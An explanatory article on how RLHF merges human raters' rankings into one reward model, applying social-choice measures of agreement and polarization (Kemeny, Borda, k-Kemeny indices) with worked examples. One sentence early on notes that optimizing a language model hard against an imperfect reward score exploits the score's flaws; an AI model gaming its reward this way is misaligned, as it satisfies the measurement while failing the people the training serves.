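# Measuring agreement and polarization among human raters before training a reward model

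## How do many raters' rankings become one reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of which of several answers is better. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or tone. Many people supply the judgments, and they often disagree. Developers usually merge all the judgments into one reward model, a second model that gives each answer a single score. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine individual preferences, includes measures of how much a group agrees and whether its disagreements fall into opposed camps. In principle, developers could apply these measures to human feedback before training on it.

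### From comparisons to scores

The best-known early account of the method is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. The researchers started with a model already trained on answers written by people. Raters ranked several responses to the same prompt, and the researchers fitted a reward model to predict those preferences. The language model then wrote responses to further prompts, the reward model scored them in place of all the raters, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty kept the language model close to its starting point, because optimizing hard against an imperfect score tends to exploit the score's flaws.

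To get from comparisons to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The chance that a rater prefers y to another response z is then

P(y preferred to z) = e^r(x,y) / (e^r(x,y) + e^r(x,z)) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The predicted chance that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. The higher-scored response has about a 73% chance of being preferred when the gap is 1, and about 88% when it is 2. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these chances, so the zero point is arbitrary. (Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the human-written demonstrations scored zero on average.) Fitting the reward model means finding the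 scores that make the observed choices most probable. Training does this by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons, where r is a response's score and σ is the logistic function.

A ranking fits into this scheme once it is split into pairs. Ranking four responses in the order A, B, C, D implies that A beats B, C and D, that B beats C and D, and that C beats D. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 comparisons. InstructGPT's raters ranked between 4 and 9 responses per prompt, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. Comparisons from the same ranking are strongly correlated. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, and they got better results by keeping all the comparisons from a prompt together in one training step. According to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of a course on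 RLHF, almost everyone now trains on comparisons reduced to one chosen and one rejected response.

### What pooling assumes

The formula has a term for the prompt and a term for each response, but none for the rater. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, that this amounts to assuming all raters share one underlying preference mechanism, so a comparison follows the same probabilities whoever makes it. Any disagreement between two raters is then treated as chance. The same assumption applies to direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

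Under this assumption, the gap between two responses' scores depends on the size of the majority, not on how firmly each rater holds their view. Suppose ten raters compare a cautious and an encouraging response to someone who wants to leave a secure job, and six prefer the cautious one. If the reward model is free to fit this pair exactly, it fits best when σ(gap) = 0.6, which makes the gap ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. That describes the group correctly if each rater would pick the cautious response six times in ten. But the fit would be the same if six raters would always pick the cautious response and four would always pick the encouraging one.

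Some researchers relax the assumption by giving each rater a reliability parameter β, which multiplies the score gap inside σ. Liu and colleagues explain that a larger β describes a rater whose choices follow the scores more closely. This helps with careless raters but does little for the four who prefer encouragement, because all raters with a positive β still lean toward the same response and differ only in how consistently they choose it.

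There is some evidence that a common scale works tolerably well, at least within one carefully chosen team. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the left-out group's preferences 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for raters whose judgments they had trained on. The drop is small, but OpenAI had hired its roughly 40 contractors partly for how well they agreed with its own researchers on a labeling task, so the result is weak evidence about a broader public.

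### What a split vote can mean

The six-to-four vote could have come about in at least three ways.

Raters may disagree because they were careless or have no settled view. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, notes that labels can get worse over a long session and that the same person may answer differently depending on their mood, the examples they have just seen and how the question is framed. If these are the only causes of disagreement, the Bradley–Terry model is roughly right, and collecting more answers will average out the noise.

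The raters may instead have real, stable tastes that vary by degrees. One likes short answers and a little warmth, another likes detail, and a third doesn't mind length but dislikes being lectured. Their rankings then spread over a wide range with no obvious gaps.

The third possibility is that the raters form two camps. *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2023) defines polarization as two camps with opposing views and few people in between, and distinguishes it from diversity, where opinions cover a whole spectrum. The difference matters for a reward model because a compromise between two camps may suit hardly anyone.

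Different patterns of disagreement among raters can produce nearly identical pooled comparisons. For example, a large group of raters might rank four responses at random, or their tastes might be so varied that each of the 24 possible orders is equally common. Alternatively, half the group might rank the responses A, B, C, D and the other half D, C, B, A. In all three cases, raters split about evenly on every pair, so a reward model fitted to the pooled pairs gives all four responses roughly the same score.

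An average rate of agreement has the same weakness. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Raters would reach that figure if every comparison had a right answer and each rater independently found it 84% of the time. They would also reach it if they never made mistakes but were unanimous on 45% of comparisons and evenly and firmly divided on the rest. More labels would help in the first case but would not remove the disagreement in the second.

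Repeating a comparison with the same rater is one way to tell whether their choice was noise or a firm preference. Distinguishing a spectrum of tastes from two camps requires each rater to judge several different comparisons, because a camp is a pattern across many comparisons. With a single pair of responses, raters can hold only two opinions, so any firm disagreement looks like two camps.

### Measuring the distance between two rankings

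Each rater's whole ranking is therefore the natural object to study. A ranking here is a complete order of the responses from best to worst, without ties, and a profile is the collection of all raters' rankings of the same responses. Social choice theorists call a ranking a "ballot", a rater a "voter" and a response a "candidate". Dai and Fleisig (2024, *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*) warn that the two settings match only loosely. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that each voter ranks all of them. But a rater sees a small sample from an endless supply of possible responses, and the reward model has to score responses that nobody has rated.

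A set of m responses contains M = m(m−1)/2 pairs. The swap distance between two rankings, also known as the Kendall tau distance, is the number of pairs they put in opposite orders. If one rater ranks four responses A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, D, B, C, the swap distance is 2, because they order B and D differently, and also C and D.

| Pair | First rater | Second rater | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
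| A and B | A first | A first | yes |
| A and C | A first | A first | yes |
| A and D | A first | A first | yes |
| B and C | B first | B first | yes |
| B and D | B first | D first | no |
| C and D | C first | D first | no |

The swap distance is 2. The name comes from an equivalent definition, the smallest number of swaps of neighboring responses that turns one ranking into the other. Here D has to move up past C and then B, which takes two swaps.

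Kendall's tau, a correlation coefficient that the statistician Maurice Kendall developed in 1938, puts the same count on a scale from −1 to 1:

tau = 1 − 2 × swap distance / M.

For the two raters above, tau = 1 − 4/6 = 1/3. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, reversed rankings have a tau of −1, and two rankings drawn at random average 0. Tau equals the share of pairs on which two raters agree minus the share on which they disagree. If InstructGPT's 72.6% is the typical rate of agreement over pairs of responses, it corresponds to an average tau of about 0.45.

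### What would count as the group's view

Swap distance compares two people. For a whole group, theorists have several candidates for the collective view, and these don't always coincide.

The simplest way to combine rankings is the majority relation, which places X above Y whenever more raters prefer X to Y than the reverse. The result may not be a ranking. In the standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, three equal groups hold the rankings X > Y > Z, Y > Z > X, and Z > X > Y. Two thirds of the people then prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. This is a majority cycle, even though each person's preferences are consistent. No set of scores can reproduce it, since X would have to score above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these comparisons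 gives all three the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, although the real split is two to one.

A Kemeny ranking, which has the smallest total swap distance to all the raters' rankings, always exists. *Outer Diversity of Structured Domains* (2026) credits the idea to a 1959 work by Kemeny. If there is no majority cycle and no pair is tied, the Kemeny ranking is the majority relation. Finding a Kemeny ranking is computationally hard in general, but nine responses have only 362,880 possible orders, so a computer can try them all.

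A response's Borda score is the number of other responses a rater ranks below it, averaged over all raters. The score depends on the size of each pairwise win, so it can disagree with the majority relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters, treated here as raters. Three rank A, B, C, D; five rank A, C, B, D; seven rank B, D, C, A; and six rank C, B, D, A. Response C wins every head-to-head contest, though it beats B by only 11 to 10. The majority relation has no cycle and gives C, B, D, A as the Kemeny ranking, with a total swap distance of 41. Yet B has the highest Borda score, 2.10 against 1.81 for C, largely because all 21 raters put B above D. The Borda order is B, C, A, D, with a total swap distance of 47, and it places A third although 13 raters rank A last.

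So even when raters' rankings produce no cycle, there can be two defensible answers to what the group prefers. The Borda answer matters here because, as Dai and Fleisig report, earlier work found that RLHF implicitly optimizes for the Borda count. They also criticize RLHF researchers for focusing almost entirely on how well a reward model generalizes to new responses and saying little about how to combine the views of people who disagree.

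In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most of their comparisons to save money, so disagreement could not show up on most prompts. They suggested that collecting several labels for the same example might help identify where a single model is unlikely to suit everyone. Faliszewski and colleagues, working on elections, have since developed tools that seem well suited to this. They pair an existing agreement index, which measures how lopsided the votes are, with a new polarization index, which measures how much better two rankings describe a group than one. Can indices like these, computed from raters' rankings before any training, show whether there is one consensus for a reward model to learn?

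## What does an agreement index measure?

An agreement index condenses a whole profile into one number for how lopsided the raters' votes are. The usual one takes the responses two at a time. For each pair, find the share of raters who prefer one response and the share who prefer the other, and subtract the smaller from the larger. This difference, the pair's gap, is 1 when all the raters agree and 0 when they split evenly. The agreement index A is the average gap over all M pairs:

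A = (1/M) × Σ |p(a, b) − p(b, a)|,

where p(a, b) is the share of raters who rank a above b, and the sum takes each pair once.

Suppose ten raters rank three responses. Six of them rank X, Y, Z and the other four rank Y, Z, X.

| Pair | Raters on each side | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 6 for X, 4 for Y | 0.2 |
| X and Z | 6 for X, 4 for Z | 0.2 |
| Y and Z | 10 for Y, 0 for Z | 1 |

Here A = (0.2 + 0.2 + 1)/3, or about 0.467. The raters disagree only about X, which six put first and four put last.

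A determines the largest share of the raters' judgments that a reward model can match. The model puts the responses in the same order for everyone, so the best it can do on any pair is side with the majority. The majority's share on a pair is (1 + gap)/2, which averages (1 + A)/2 across all pairs, or 73.3% in this case. No set of scores can match more than 73.3% of these ten raters' judgments, however much data the developers collect. In the earlier example of 21 voters with four candidates, A is 0.349 and the limit is 67.5%, even though all 21 agree about one of the six pairs.

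### The link to the Kemeny ranking

*Metric Geometry for Ranking-Based Voting* (Duchin and Tapp, 2026) writes each ranking as a list of signs, one for each pair of responses. The sign is +1 if the rater prefers the first response of the pair and −1 if they prefer the second. With the pairs in the order XY, XZ, YZ, the ranking X, Y, Z becomes (+1, +1, +1) and Y, Z, X becomes (−1, −1, +1). The swap distance between two rankings is the number of places where their lists differ.

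Averaging the ten raters' lists gives (0.2, 0.2, 1). The absolute values of these entries are the gaps, and their mean is A. The signs give the majority relation. All three are positive, so it orders the items X, Y, Z, which is the Kemeny ranking. Six raters hold this ranking and four are two swaps away from it, so the total swap distance from the Kemeny ranking to the raters' rankings, κ1, is 8.

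The same figure follows from A. Whichever way a ranking orders a pair, it contradicts the raters on the other side. If it sides with the majority, it contradicts the minority, which is n(1 − gap)/2 raters. Adding this up over all the pairs gives

κ1 = nM(1 − A)/2.

For the ten raters, the formula gives 10 × 3 × 0.533/2 = 8. Faliszewski and colleagues prove that it holds for every profile without a majority cycle.

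When there is a cycle, the formula gives a lower bound on κ1, because on each pair any ranking contradicts at least as many raters as are in the minority. There is also an upper bound of nM/2. Each rater's swap distances to a ranking and to its reverse add up to M, so one of the two has a total distance of at most nM/2 across the n raters. The lower bound requires only counting votes, but finding κ1 is computationally hard for long lists of responses, even with only four raters.

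In Condorcet's cycle, three raters give the rankings X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. Every gap is 1/3, so A = 1/3. The formula gives 3 × 3 × (2/3)/2 = 3, but κ1 = 4, because even the best rankings, such as X, Y, Z, are at swap distances of 0, 2 and 2 from the raters.

The averaged list, (1/3, −1/3, 1/3), explains the difference, because no ranking has that pattern of signs. Of the eight possible patterns of three signs, six are rankings and two are cycles. Any ranking therefore has to override one of the three two-to-one majorities, which contradicts two raters instead of one. In general, κ1 exceeds the formula by the combined margins, counted in raters, of the majorities that the Kemeny ranking overrides. This excess is positive when there is a majority cycle and zero otherwise, so comparing the two numbers reveals a cycle. A cycle also lowers the maximum number of judgments a reward model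 can match. Siding with every majority would match 6 of the three raters' 9 judgments, but no ranking matches more than 5.

### The case for averaging the gaps

Averaging the gaps is natural, but one could also take the smallest gap, or square the gaps before averaging. Social choice theorists often choose a measure by listing properties it should have, called axioms, and proving that only one measure has them all. Can, Ozkes and Storcken did this for 1 − A, which they call polarization, in *Measuring polarization in preferences* (2015). Their later *Generalized Measures of Polarization in Preferences* (2017) needs only two axioms to single out a slightly wider family of measures.

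The first axiom, regularity, requires the measure to lie between 0 and 1. It must be 0 when all raters have the same ranking and 1 when half hold one ranking and the other half hold its reverse. This rules out a raw total such as κ1, which grows with the number of raters. It also rules out a count of distinct rankings, which is only two when raters split into opposed halves.

The second axiom, additivity, applies when two groups of raters are merged. Two groups' profiles are conflict-free if on no pair of responses does a majority in one oppose a majority in the other. For such groups, the axiom requires the merged group's polarization to be the average of the two groups' values, weighted by size. For example, the ten-rater profile can be split into two raters who rank X, Y, Z and the remaining eight. The eight are split four against four on two of the pairs and are unanimous on the third,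 so their polarization is 2/3. The other two agree completely, so their polarization is 0. The groups are conflict-free because an even split has no majority. The weighted average is 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.533, which equals 1 − A for all ten raters.

Without the conflict-free condition, the axiom would require the whole group to have a polarization of 0, even though its two subgroups disagree. The six raters who rank X, Y, Z have a polarization of 0 among themselves, and so do the four who rank Y, Z, X.

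Additivity also rules out squaring the gaps. Suppose one rater prefers X to Y, and two others are split. The single rater has polarization 0 and the pair has polarization 1, so the axiom requires 2/3 for all three together. The merged group has a gap of 1/3. Without squaring, its polarization is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, as required, but squaring the gap gives 1 − (1/3)² = 8/9.

Can and colleagues prove that any index satisfying regularity and additivity is a weighted average over the pairs. The index equals 1 − A only when the weights are equal. Equal weights follow from neutrality, one of the 2015 axioms, which requires that relabeling the responses not change the result. Whether neutrality is desirable depends on the purpose. A developer might reasonably give more weight to disagreement between a safe and a dangerous response than to disagreement between two styles of greeting.

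The 2017 paper's printed formula for equal weights gives half the correct value. It sums the minorities over ordered pairs, which counts each pair twice, and divides by 2nM. When half the raters exactly oppose the other half, each minority has n/2 raters, so the sum is 2M × n/2 = nM and the formula gives 1/2. Regularity requires a value of 1, and the paper's lemma requires weights that sum to 2, but these sum to 1. Dividing by nM instead corrects the error and gives exactly 1 − A. The error does not affect the theorem.

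Raters do not always supply complete rankings. Can and colleagues show that their result still holds when raters may rank responses as equal. In *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes*, Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues (2026) extend A to rankings that list only the top few places. They replace each pair's gap with the share of raters who leave both responses unranked, if that share is larger. So if seven out of ten raters list neither Y nor Z, those seven count as agreeing about that pair.

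Agreement is harder to measure with yes-or-no ratings. *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (2026), by Faliszewski, Mertlová and others, tests the obvious counterpart of A, which compares the shares of people approving and disapproving each item. In simulations of 60 people rating 60 items at random, the index averaged 0.10 when people approved items half the time and 0.49 when they approved them a quarter of the time. The second score was higher because most people rejected most items, and the index counts shared rejection as agreement. By symmetry, it would also be high for thumbs-up data in which raters approve nearly everything.

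### Comparing raters instead of responses

Average pairwise tau, a close relative of A, is the mean of Kendall's tau over all pairs of raters. The ten raters in the example form 45 pairs. Of these, 21 have identical rankings and a tau of 1, while the other 24 are two swaps apart and have a tau of −1/3. The average is (21 − 8)/45, or 0.289.

The same number can be found from the gaps. Let Q be the average of the squared gaps. Then

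average pairwise tau = (nQ − 1)/(n − 1).

The formula follows from the product of two raters' signs for a pair of responses, which is +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree. Tau is the average of this product over the response pairs. For each response pair, the products for all ordered combinations of raters, including each rater with themselves, add up to the square of the sum of signs, which is n² times the squared gap. Subtracting the n self-comparisons, dividing by n(n − 1) and averaging over the response pairs gives the formula. Here Q = (0.04 + 0.04 + 1)/3 = 0.36, so average pairwise tau is (3.6 − 1)/9 = 0.289. With many raters, average pairwise tau is close to Q.

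Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz (2012), in *Measuring the Cohesiveness of Preferences*, place A and Q in one family of measures of cohesiveness, meaning how similar a group's rankings are. Their axioms, which include equal treatment of all raters and all responses, leave one free parameter, γ, between 1/4 and 3/4. γ is the cohesiveness of four raters who split three to one on every pair of responses. Setting γ to 1/2 gives A, and setting it to 1/4 gives Q. Values in between give weighted averages of the two.

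A and Q differ in how much they change when one rater switches sides. If a five-to-five split becomes six to four, or a nine-to-one split becomes unanimous, the gap rises by 0.2, so both changes have the same effect on A. The squared gap rises by 0.04 in the first case and by 0.36 in the second. Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz prove that, given their other axioms, A is the only measure for which the effect of a switch does not depend on the size of the majority. They do not argue that this is better than the alternative, and it is hard to see a general reason why it should be.

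Average pairwise tau does not belong to the family because it changes when every rater is duplicated. If two raters share a ranking and a third has the reverse ranking, the average tau is −1/3. With two copies of each rater, it is −1/15, although the pattern of opinion is the same. In both cases, Q is 1/9 and A is 1/3.

Computing both A and Q can be worthwhile. A is at least Q, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 does not increase it, and at most the square root of Q. InstructGPT's raters had an average tau of about 0.45. In a large group with that average, A could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.67. The ends of this range match the two explanations given earlier for how often those raters agreed. A is about 0.67 if they make independent errors at the same rate on every comparison, and 0.45 if they are unanimous on some comparisons and evenly divided on the rest.

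The best possible reward model would match about 84% of judgments in the first case and 72.5% in the second. OpenAI's reward models matched 72.4% of the judgments of raters whose data they were trained on. If these percentages describe similar comparisons, the models were well short of the limit if the first case applies and almost at it if the second does. The agreement rate alone can't show which case applies. The index A could tell them apart, but only with many raters on each comparison.

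### Three families of diversity measures

In *Measuring Diversity of Preferences in a Group*, Hashemi and Endriss describe three families of measures for a group's diversity rather than its agreement.

The first counts distinct views. Its simplest version is the number of different rankings minus one, which is 1 for the ten raters. It would still be 1 if nine raters held one ranking and the tenth held the other.

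The second family combines the distances between raters. In the ten-rater profile, 24 pairs of raters are two swaps apart, so the total swap distance is 48. This total is average pairwise tau on a different scale.

The third measures how far the raters are from a compromise. If the compromise is the majority relation, the raters' total distance from it is nM(1 − A)/2, even when the majority relation is a cycle, so A is an index of this kind. For the ten raters, the total distance is 8. Other compromises are possible, such as the ranking by Borda score.

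Hashemi and Endriss tested the measures on simulated groups of 50 people ranking five options. They drew a million groups with random rankings and another million from the real course preferences of 153 students at a university in Kraków. Real preferences have some structure, so a good measure should show less diversity in the student groups than in the random ones. The number of distinct rankings showed this difference least clearly. It also took only 22 different values across the million random groups, compared with 94 for the distance to the majority relation and 660 for the total swap distance between raters. They concluded that summed distances were the most useful measures. Summed distances do distinguish groups more finely, but that doesn't necessarily mean they measure the right thing.

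They then used the random groups and the total swap distance to check whether voting methods have more problems in more diverse groups. As diversity rose, majority cycles became more common, and voting rules more often picked different winners. People also became less satisfied with the Borda winner, the option with the highest Borda score. Satisfaction means the share of the other options that a person ranks below the winner. It is 100% in a unanimous group, and it fell close to 50%, the lowest value possible for a Borda winner, in the most diverse groups.

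The last result may be relevant to reward models, since there is evidence that RLHF implicitly follows the Borda count. But the experiment drew each person's ranking independently at random, and groups formed this way hardly ever split into two opposed camps. The experiment therefore shows what happens as scattered disagreement grows, but not whether a divided group with the same total distance would behave the same way.

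### Two very different groups with the same A

Suppose two groups of six raters each rank three responses, X, Y and Z. In the first group, three raters rank them X, Y, Z and three rank them Z, Y, X. In the second, each rater gives a different one of the six possible rankings.

| Measure | Two opposed halves | One rater per ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| κ1 | 9 | 9 |
| Average pairwise tau | −0.2 | −0.2 |
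| Total swap distance between raters | 27 | 27 |
| Distinct rankings | 2 | 6 |

Both groups split three to three on every pair, so every measure built on the pairwise votes has the same value for both. Only the number of distinct rankings differs, and in practice that number is a poor indicator of whether a group is divided into camps. With nine responses, members of the same camp would rarely agree on all 36 pairs, so nearly every rater in a divided group could have a different ranking, as in a group with no camps.

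The tie follows from the axioms for 1 − A. A group spread evenly over all the rankings can be divided into pairs of raters with exactly opposite views. By regularity, each pair has a polarization of 1. Each pair of raters is also evenly split on every pair of responses, so no pair of raters conflicts with another. Additivity then gives the whole group a polarization of 1, the same as for two opposing camps.

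Can and colleagues acknowledge this and note that any measure based only on pairwise counts has the same problem. Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz point out that a group split into two opposed halves could intuitively count as more cohesive than an evenly spread one, since each half agrees completely within itself, or as more divided and more likely to end in conflict. Faliszewski and colleagues argue that 1 − A measures disagreement rather than polarization or diversity, and that name fits what the formula does. They also found that most of the other indices in the literature generalize A, correlate closely with it on their data, or can take only a few values.

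Developers can compute A without knowing which rater made which judgment, so A can't show whether the raters who dissent on one pair also dissent on the next. The polarization index does take into account who made each judgment.

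## How is polarization told apart from other disagreement?

Raters in two opposed camps can split on every pair of responses in the same proportions as raters who hold every possible opinion. Two rankings describe the two camps perfectly but only roughly describe the wider spread of opinion. Faliszewski and colleagues based their 2023 polarization index on this difference in how well a few rankings represent a whole group.

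Their starting point is a generalization of the Kemeny ranking. Choose k rankings, match each rater to whichever of the k is nearest, and add up the swap distances. The smallest total that any choice of k rankings can achieve is the k-Kemeny distance, κk. With k = 1, this is the familiar κ1, the raters' total distance from the Kemeny ranking. An extra ranking never raises the total, and κk reaches 0 once there are as many rankings as distinct opinions. The polarization index P is the drop from one ranking to two, on a scale from 0 to 1:

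P = 2(κ1 − κ2)/(nM),

where n is the number of raters and M the number of response pairs. The factor of 2 is there because κ1 can't exceed nM/2.

### Two profiles with the same agreement

The two groups of six raters compared earlier both have A = 0 and κ1 = 9. In the first group, three raters rank the responses X, Y, Z and three rank them Z, Y, X. With one ranking for each camp, κ2 = 0. The six raters make 18 pairwise judgments between them, so P = 2 × 9/18 = 1.

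In the second group, each rater gives a different one of the six possible orders. The two rankings for κ2 could be X, Y, Z and Z, Y, X.

| Rater's ranking | Swaps from X, Y, Z | Swaps from Z, Y, X | Swaps from the nearer one |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| X, Z, Y | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Y, X, Z | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Y, Z, X | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Z, X, Y | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Z, Y, X | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 9 | 4 |

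No other pair of rankings can give a total below 4, because two rankings can match only two of these raters exactly and the other four are each at least one swap away. So κ2 = 4 and P = 2 × 5/18, or 0.556. Unlike A, P distinguishes the two groups.

Still, a P of 0.556 is high for a group with no camps. It is this high because the group contains the exact opposite of every order, and a ranking of only three responses can't be very far from both an order and its opposite. The effect shrinks as the number of responses grows. For a group containing all orders equally often, Faliszewski and colleagues report a P of 0.232 with 8 responses, 0.13 with 20 and 0.024 with 500. A raw value of P is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what chance alone would produce. With only two responses, P adds no information beyond A, because two rankings always cover every rater and P equals 1 − A.

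### Splitting disagreement into two parts

When there is no majority cycle, κ1 = nM(1 − A)/2, so 1 − A = 2κ1/(nM). Writing κ1 as (κ1 − κ2) + κ2 gives

1 − A = P + 2κ2/(nM).

The left side is the raters' total disagreement. On the right, P is the part that dividing the raters into two groups accounts for, and the remainder is the disagreement within those groups. For the opposed halves, the equation becomes 1 = 1 + 0. For the six different orders, it becomes 1 = 0.556 + 0.444. For the earlier ten raters, six with the order X, Y, Z and four with Y, Z, X, total disagreement is 0.533, and all of it is P.

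P and the remainder don't add up to 1 − A when the majority preferences form a cycle. In Condorcet's example with three raters, κ1 = 4 and κ2 = 2, so P and the remainder are both 0.444. Their sum is 0.889, but 1 − A is only 0.667. The extra 0.222 arises because any single ranking has to go against a majority.

One ranking contradicts at least κ1 of the raters' nM judgments, and two rankings contradict at least κ2. P is therefore twice the reduction in the share of contradicted judgments from allowing a second ranking. The reduction is 9 of 18 judgments for the opposed halves and 5 of 18 for the six different orders. A developer can treat P/2 as the most that a second reward model could add to the share of matched judgments on these responses, compared with the best single model. Getting the full benefit would require knowing which model suits each rater.

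### How well does the index pick out polarized groups?

Faliszewski and colleagues tested P on 292 profiles, each with 96 raters and 8 responses. Computer models generated nearly all of them, and 24 came from sampling real votes, including ballots from a Dublin constituency and a survey about sushi. They measured how far each profile was from three pure cases: unanimity, two opposed halves, and all orders equally common. Eight responses have 40,320 orders, so they approximated the last case with 96 rankings. The distance between two profiles was the number of swaps needed to turn one into the other, after matching their responses and raters to minimize that number.

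Profiles closer to opposed halves had a higher P, and the correlation between P and that distance was stronger than −0.9. The agreement index correlated just as strongly with distance from unanimity, and a diversity index, described below, did so with distance from all orders.

Some individual results also fit intuition. For example, eight responses might differ only in length, with each rater preferring responses closer to their own ideal length. In one model, each rater's ideal length is random, and a quarter of raters rank the responses from shortest to longest or the reverse. In another, every order consistent with some ideal length is equally likely, and only about 1.5% of raters have one of those two extreme orders. P is higher under the first model, as expected when more raters are at the extremes.

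This is decent evidence that P behaves as its formula suggests, but not much more. P and the distances are both calculated by counting swaps, so some correlation was to be expected. All the profiles were the same size, and nobody asked people whether the groups with a high P looked polarized.

### Small camps and gradual spreads

Suppose a share q of the raters, at most half, ranks everything in the reverse of everyone else's order. The best single ranking follows the majority and contradicts the minority on every pair, so κ1 = qnM. Two rankings satisfy everyone, so κ2 = 0 and

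P = 2q.

An opposed minority of 10% produces a P of only 0.2, even though the two camps disagree about every pair.

If the minority disagrees with the majority on only a share d of the pairs, then P = 2qd. So P is also 0.2 when two equal groups disagree on a fifth of the pairs. It makes sense to report the sizes of the two groups and the distance between their rankings along with P, since computing κ2 produces both.

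P does not require a gap between the camps either. Imagine a chain of rankings that goes from one order to its reverse one swap at a time, with raters spread evenly along it. Raters are on average M/4 swaps from the middle ranking, but only M/8 from the nearer of two rankings placed a quarter of the way from each end. With a long chain, P is therefore about 0.25, the same as for a wholly opposed minority of 12.5%. The remainder distinguishes the two cases, since it is about 0.25 for the even spread and 0 for the minority.

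Aranda, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure*, instead define polarization as resistance to consensus. They place each person's opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 and find the least total movement that would bring everyone to a single point. The simplest form of their measure corresponds to κ1, not κ1 − κ2. They prove that it equals the largest possible value minus the distance to an even split between the two ends, so it measures closeness to maximum disagreement. This works on a scale because disagreement reaches its maximum only when half the people are at each end, and an even spread over the scale gets only half that maximum. Rankings allow many kinds of maximum disagreement, including both of the six-rater groups, so κ1 alone isn't enough to identify polarization.

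The simplest form of their measure also gives an opposed minority a score of 2q, relative to the maximum. A more general form raises the size of each group to a power α and the distance each group moves to a power β. With α above 1, small groups count for less than their share. Aranda and colleagues compared the measure with 60 polarization researchers' ratings of 15 hypothetical distributions of opinion. The version with α = 2 and β = 1.15 ranked the distributions much as the experts did, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.89. By its formula, a wholly opposed minority of 10% gets about 4% of the maximum score, so P is not the only measure that gives small minorities low scores. Experts seem to use "polarization" to mean conflict between large groups, which is a different concern from whether a small group's views go unheard.

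### Three or more camps

Faliszewski and colleagues use "fragmentation" for groups with several separate camps, and P can be misleading about such groups. Suppose six raters form three pairs, and the raters within each pair agree. One pair ranks three items XYZ, another YZX, and the third ZXY. Their P is 0.444, lower than the 0.556 for six raters who all rank the items differently. Fitting more central rankings to the group reveals the three camps.

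| Six raters | κ1 | κ2 | κ3 | κ4 | κ5 | P | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed halves | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Three like-minded pairs | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.444 | 0.556 |
| One rater per order | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.556 | 0.706 |

The total drops to 0 at the third ranking for the three pairs, but it declines slowly for the six different orders, where each ranking after the second satisfies just one more rater.

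The last column is the diversity index from the same paper, which adds up the whole sequence:

D = (κ1 + κ2/2 + κ3/3 + … + κn/n)/(nM).

The idea is that a diverse group remains hard to summarize even with many rankings. Dividing each term by k gives later terms less weight. Faliszewski and colleagues acknowledge that the scaling needs improvement. D is always 0.5 when two halves of the group hold opposite rankings, but when all orders are equally common, it keeps growing as responses are added and can exceed 1. It also depends on the number of raters, because a small group can't include every order.

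Later papers have not settled on a replacement. Faliszewski and colleagues, in their work on rankings that list only the top places, average the first five terms with equal weight, divide by nM and double the result. This version gives 0.2 for the opposed halves and 0.42 for the six different orders. Faliszewski, Sornat and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores*, write that the right weights and scaling are not obvious. They mostly compare the sequences directly, counting one group as more diverse than another of the same size if none of its terms is smaller and at least one is larger. The six different orders are more diverse by this test than either of the other groups in the table. The opposed halves and the three pairs are not comparable, since the halves have the larger κ1 and the pairs have the larger κ2. Comparing sequences directly seems the more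 honest approach, and a developer who has computed κ1 and κ2 can usually get the next few terms with little extra work.

The silhouette score is another way to choose the number of camps. It compares each rater's average distance to the others in their cluster with their average distance to the nearest other cluster. Duchin and Tapp tried it on simulated elections with nine candidates. Two clusters clearly scored best when they planted two camps, even with very noisy ballots, but when they planted three camps, two and three clusters looked equally good at the higher noise levels.

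Real data can be just as ambiguous. In a 2017 council election in Edinburgh with 11,315 ballots, the silhouette score was highest for two clusters, of 6,513 and 4,802 voters. Three clusters scored nearly as well and closely matched the party of each voter's first choice. Both groupings are reasonable, but P would reflect only the two-cluster grouping.

### Finding the two best rankings

Computing κ2 exactly means finding the best pair among all possible rankings. Four responses have 24 rankings and 276 pairs of rankings, so a computer can try them all. Seven responses have about 12.7 million pairs, which is still manageable, but nine have about 66 billion.

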